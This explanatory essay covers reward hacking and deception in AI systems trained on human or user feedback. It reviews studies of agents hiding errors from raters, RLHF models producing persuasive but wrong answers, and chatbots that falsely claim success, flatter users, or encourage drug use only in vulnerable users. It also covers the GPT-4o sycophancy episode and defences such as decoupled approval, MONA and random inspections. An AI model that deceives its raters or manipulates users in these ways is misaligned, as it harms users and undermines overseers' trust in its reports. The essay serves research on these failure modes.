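In 2017, researchers used human comparisons to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand instead learned to move between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) cites this case and analyses what happens when raters see only part of what an agent does.

In their model, a rater sees some observations, forms beliefs about what probably happened, and judges the behaviour by its expected return under those beliefs. An agent trained on these judgements maximises how good its behaviour looks. The difference between the apparent and true average returns of a policy π is

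J_obs(π) − J(π) = E⁺(π) − E⁻(π)

J_obs is the apparent return, and J is the true return. E⁺ and E⁻ are the average amounts by which the rater overestimates and underestimates the agent's runs, respectively.

The policy that looks best maximizes J_obs, and the policy that is best maximizes J. If neither policy maximizes both, the first has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the second, so the left side of the equation is larger for it. Either its E⁺ must be higher or its E⁻ must be lower. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation, because the agent looks better by causing more overestimation. They call the second overjustification, because the agent gives up true return to avoid underestimation. At least one of them must occur if the observations contain no random noise.

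Suppose an agent is asked to install a program, and attempts succeed half the time. A success is worth 6, a failure with a visible error is worth −5, and not trying is worth 0. If the agent hides the error message, a failure is worth −6 because it is harder to repair later. The rater sees only a log, which shows a message after a success but is empty if the agent doesn't try or hides a failure. The table shows how each choice looks to a rater who thinks 10 per cent of empty logs come from hidden failures.

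| Agent's choice | True average | Apparent average |
|---|---|---|
| Tries, with errors visible | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tries, and hides any error | 0 | 2.7 |
| Does not try | 0 | −0.6 |

Hiding errors looks best by a wide margin, and the rater's suspicion helps less than one might expect. Even if the rater thinks an empty log means a hidden failure 80 per cent of the time, hiding errors appears to be worth 0.6, because a probable failure still looks slightly better than a certain one. These values are invented, but Lang and colleagues found that agents in a similar task with a simulated rater switched behaviour at the threshold of suspicion that the theory predicted.

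Too much suspicion from the rater causes overjustification. In another task, a successful installation leaves no message unless the agent turns on a long, detailed log that the rater dislikes reading. The agent produces the log if the rater assumes that no message means the agent did nothing, but skips the installation if the rater is confident that no message means success. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

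The learning algorithm can correct for the rater's limited view if it knows what the rater believes. This correction produced the best policy in three of four small tests, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. Even with this correction, some information never reaches the rater. A successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so the ratings can't show how much the rater would object to that setting. Beliefs also differ between people, and nobody can list what a rater believes about every detail of a complex task.

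### Convincing raters without being correct

Raters can miss mistakes even when they have all the information they need, if they don't have time to check it. Training on raters' judgements, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), may therefore teach a language model to sound right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests.

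The people judged outputs from before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which was which. For the reading task, the researchers trained one model with a task-specific reward model and another with a general one built from users' preferences between chatbots. For the programming task, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. In the table, the error rate is the share of all verdicts that were wrong. The false-positive rate covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, and is the share of those wrong outputs that people accepted.

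| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Error rate, before and after | False-positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Accuracy hardly changed in any of these cases. An error rate of 58.5 per cent on a choice between two answers is worse than chance. People put in at least as much effort as before, using the full three minutes on the reading task both times and spending slightly longer on the programs written after training. These programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. On the reading task, the trained models invented more plausible evidence and contradicted themselves less often.

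The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read, so three minutes was enough to judge an argument but not to check it against the whole text. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the models had even less information. The training code cut the texts so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions became unanswerable, and the reward models never received the texts at all. When a model can't find the right answer and its reward model can't recognise it, training can only make the model's answers more persuasive.

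Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full texts. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. When they withheld the texts again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the missing texts alone don't explain the original result.

They didn't repeat the human study or test the task-specific reward model. The programming experiment also had shortened inputs, but this affected only about a third of the problems, so that result may be more robust. The original researchers replied that limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators can't check everything either. That is true of many rating jobs, but the paper presented its training as standard practice and didn't mention that the models lacked the texts. The experiment is better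 evidence of what happens when neither the model nor the judge can check the facts than of what RLHF usually does.

### When users supply the reward

Companies can also train a chatbot on its users' ratings, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These cost nothing to collect, but they come from the person the chatbot is meant to help, who may be upset, lonely or easily led. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on such ratings in four settings. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings.

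- In conversations resembling therapy, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft if the user wanted encouragement.
- When a booking failed, it learned to claim success or to talk the user out of the trip.
- When users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- On political questions, it learned to agree strongly with the user's view, however extreme.

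The model had already received safety training and behaved well in most of these settings at first, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy users so that only a minority rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when this minority was 2 per cent of users, the chatbot learned to identify them from background details in the conversation and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

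Even such a small group can change which policy is best. Suppose a thumbs-up is worth 1 and a thumbs-down −1. Sensible users, who make up 98 per cent, approve only of sensible advice, and the other 2 per cent approve only of encouragement. Giving everyone sensible advice earns an average of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, while encouraging everyone earns −0.96. A chatbot that can tell the groups apart earns 1 by giving each what it rewards. This is the best policy under this reward, but it gains only 0.04 over sensible advice, so a company watching average satisfaction would hardly notice. An auditor who read 100 random conversations would find about two with vulnerable users.

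The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Mixing safety examples into training reduced harmful behaviour only a little but improved scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Having another AI model remove bad conversations from the training data worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation that the filter missed.

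The study's main weakness is that it had no real users. Language models played the users and rated answers as the researchers instructed, so the study doesn't show how many real people rate chatbots this way. The researchers also describe the smoking scenario as unrealistic because users who took the harmful advice always had a good experience. The study does show that training can lead a chatbot to find and exploit a vulnerable minority, if one exists and can be recognized from what its members say.

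In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward. The new version flattered people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI believed that the ratings and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. It had first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it put too much weight on short-term feedback.

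OpenAI's automated tests had generally looked good, and none of its release checks measured flattery. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released the update anyway because of the positive results from users. One measure in that user trial was the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down rating that the update had added to training. If people reward flattery, this rating will make a flattering model look better in the trial as well.

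The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. It later promised to test for flattery before releases and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good.

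The OpenAI case is evidence from a product with real users that a reward can favour pleasing people over helping them, and that trials based on the same people's reactions can miss this. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it had changed several things at once, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. It also doesn't show that the model singled out vulnerable people, as the simulated model did.

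### Changing what the person wants

A reward based on ratings can also encourage an agent to change the people who give them. Williams and colleagues, citing a 2024 paper by Carroll and others, write that people's emotions, beliefs and preferences can all be changed. It may then be unclear which preferences the agent should serve.

Suppose a news app can show a reader long articles or angry video clips. At first, the reader values a week of articles at 6 and a week of clips at 3. After two weeks of clips, the reader values a week of articles at 2 and a week of clips at 9. The table compares the two policies over ten weeks.

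| Preferences used to judge | Ten weeks of articles | Ten weeks of clips |
|---|---|---|
| The reader's original ones | 60 | 30 |
| The ones that the clips produce | 20 | 90 |
| Whatever the reader prefers each week | 60 | 78 |

An agent trained on weekly ratings will show clips, because the later ratings more than make up for those from the first two weeks. The reader rates honestly and sees exactly what the app shows, so more accurate ratings wouldn't solve the problem.

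Using the original preferences would protect the reader from this, but it would also rule out many good changes. Someone who begins piano lessons may dislike practising and later be glad to have learned. Using the later preferences would allow for that, but it would also permit any influence that leaves people content with the result, so an agent could justify what it did by the preferences it had created.

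A designer might allow only changes that the person approves of both beforehand and afterwards. This would exclude the clips if the reader would have objected at the start, and allow the piano lessons if the learner had chosen them. It would also exclude changes that people welcome only in hindsight. An agent can also influence the approval people give in advance.

Another option, the counterfactual approach, is to judge the agent by what the person would have wanted if it had followed a harmless policy. Everitt and colleagues suggest that this may indicate what a user wants when nobody has manipulated them. This approach is easier to apply to a robot that can stand still than to a news app, because any selection of news may change readers' interests. To choose a harmless policy, people therefore have to decide which influences are acceptable, and they can't use ratings to decide this.

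### Defences and what they cost

One defence, which Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback, separates the feedback from the action the agent has just taken by having people judge hypothetical actions. In decoupled approval, a version that Uesato and others proposed in 2020, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, and asks a person to judge the other.

Suppose the robot with the faulty screen jolts it on 10 per cent of stops, and each jolt makes the screen record a 10 whatever the customer enters. A customer's honest rating would be 7 for a smooth stop and 0 for a jolt. With ordinary feedback, jolts earn 10 and smooth stops earn 7. With decoupled feedback, a question about either action has the same 10 per cent chance of returning a false 10. Questions about smooth stops therefore return an average of 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 10 = 7.3, and questions about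 jolts return 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the robot learns to stop smoothly.

This works only if tampering affects the answers about both actions in the same way. If a jolt made the screen record high scores specifically for jolts, the robot would learn to jolt. The person must also predict whether an action is good without seeing its result, which removes one of the main advantages of human ratings. If customers have already stopped caring about punctuality because of late deliveries, they will approve of lateness when asked about it hypothetically.

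Another defence, MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, 2025), keeps the agent from learning to manipulate the judge first and collect the reward later. It trains each action only on its immediate result and on an overseer's approval, which depends on how useful the action looks for the future. Suppose moving the camera lowers the robot's reward by 0.1 now and raises the reward for its next photograph by 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, ordinary training values the move at −0.1 + 0.9 = 0.8. Under MONA, no reward passes back from the photograph, so the robot learns to move the camera only if the overseer approves.

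With this method, however, the agent can't learn a good long-term plan by trial and error if the overseer doesn't see the point of its early steps. The method also depends on the overseer's judgement, which a persuasive agent may be able to influence. It does little to prevent manipulation that earns an immediate reward. In Williams and colleagues' therapy and political settings, the chatbot gave a single reply and the user rated it right away, so there was no later reward to remove.

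Raters who know more are harder to mislead, whatever the training method. The strongest evidence for this is Chandna and colleagues' comparison of training with and without the full texts, though its judge was automated. Human raters need time to learn more. Giving Wen and colleagues' participants 15 minutes to read each text instead of three would have required five times as many hours. Some facts, such as the effect of advice a year later, can't be known when the rating is due.

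Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few judgements made with full information with many quicker ones. For the campus robot, inspectors could open one parcel in 20. If hiding a crushed corner raises the customer's rating by 2 points, the penalty for getting caught must be more than 40 points for hiding to lose the robot points on average. The inspections must also be unpredictable. If the robot can tell which customers will open the parcel in front of it, it can learn to hide damage only from the others, much as the simulated chatbot learned to encourage only the users who would reward it.
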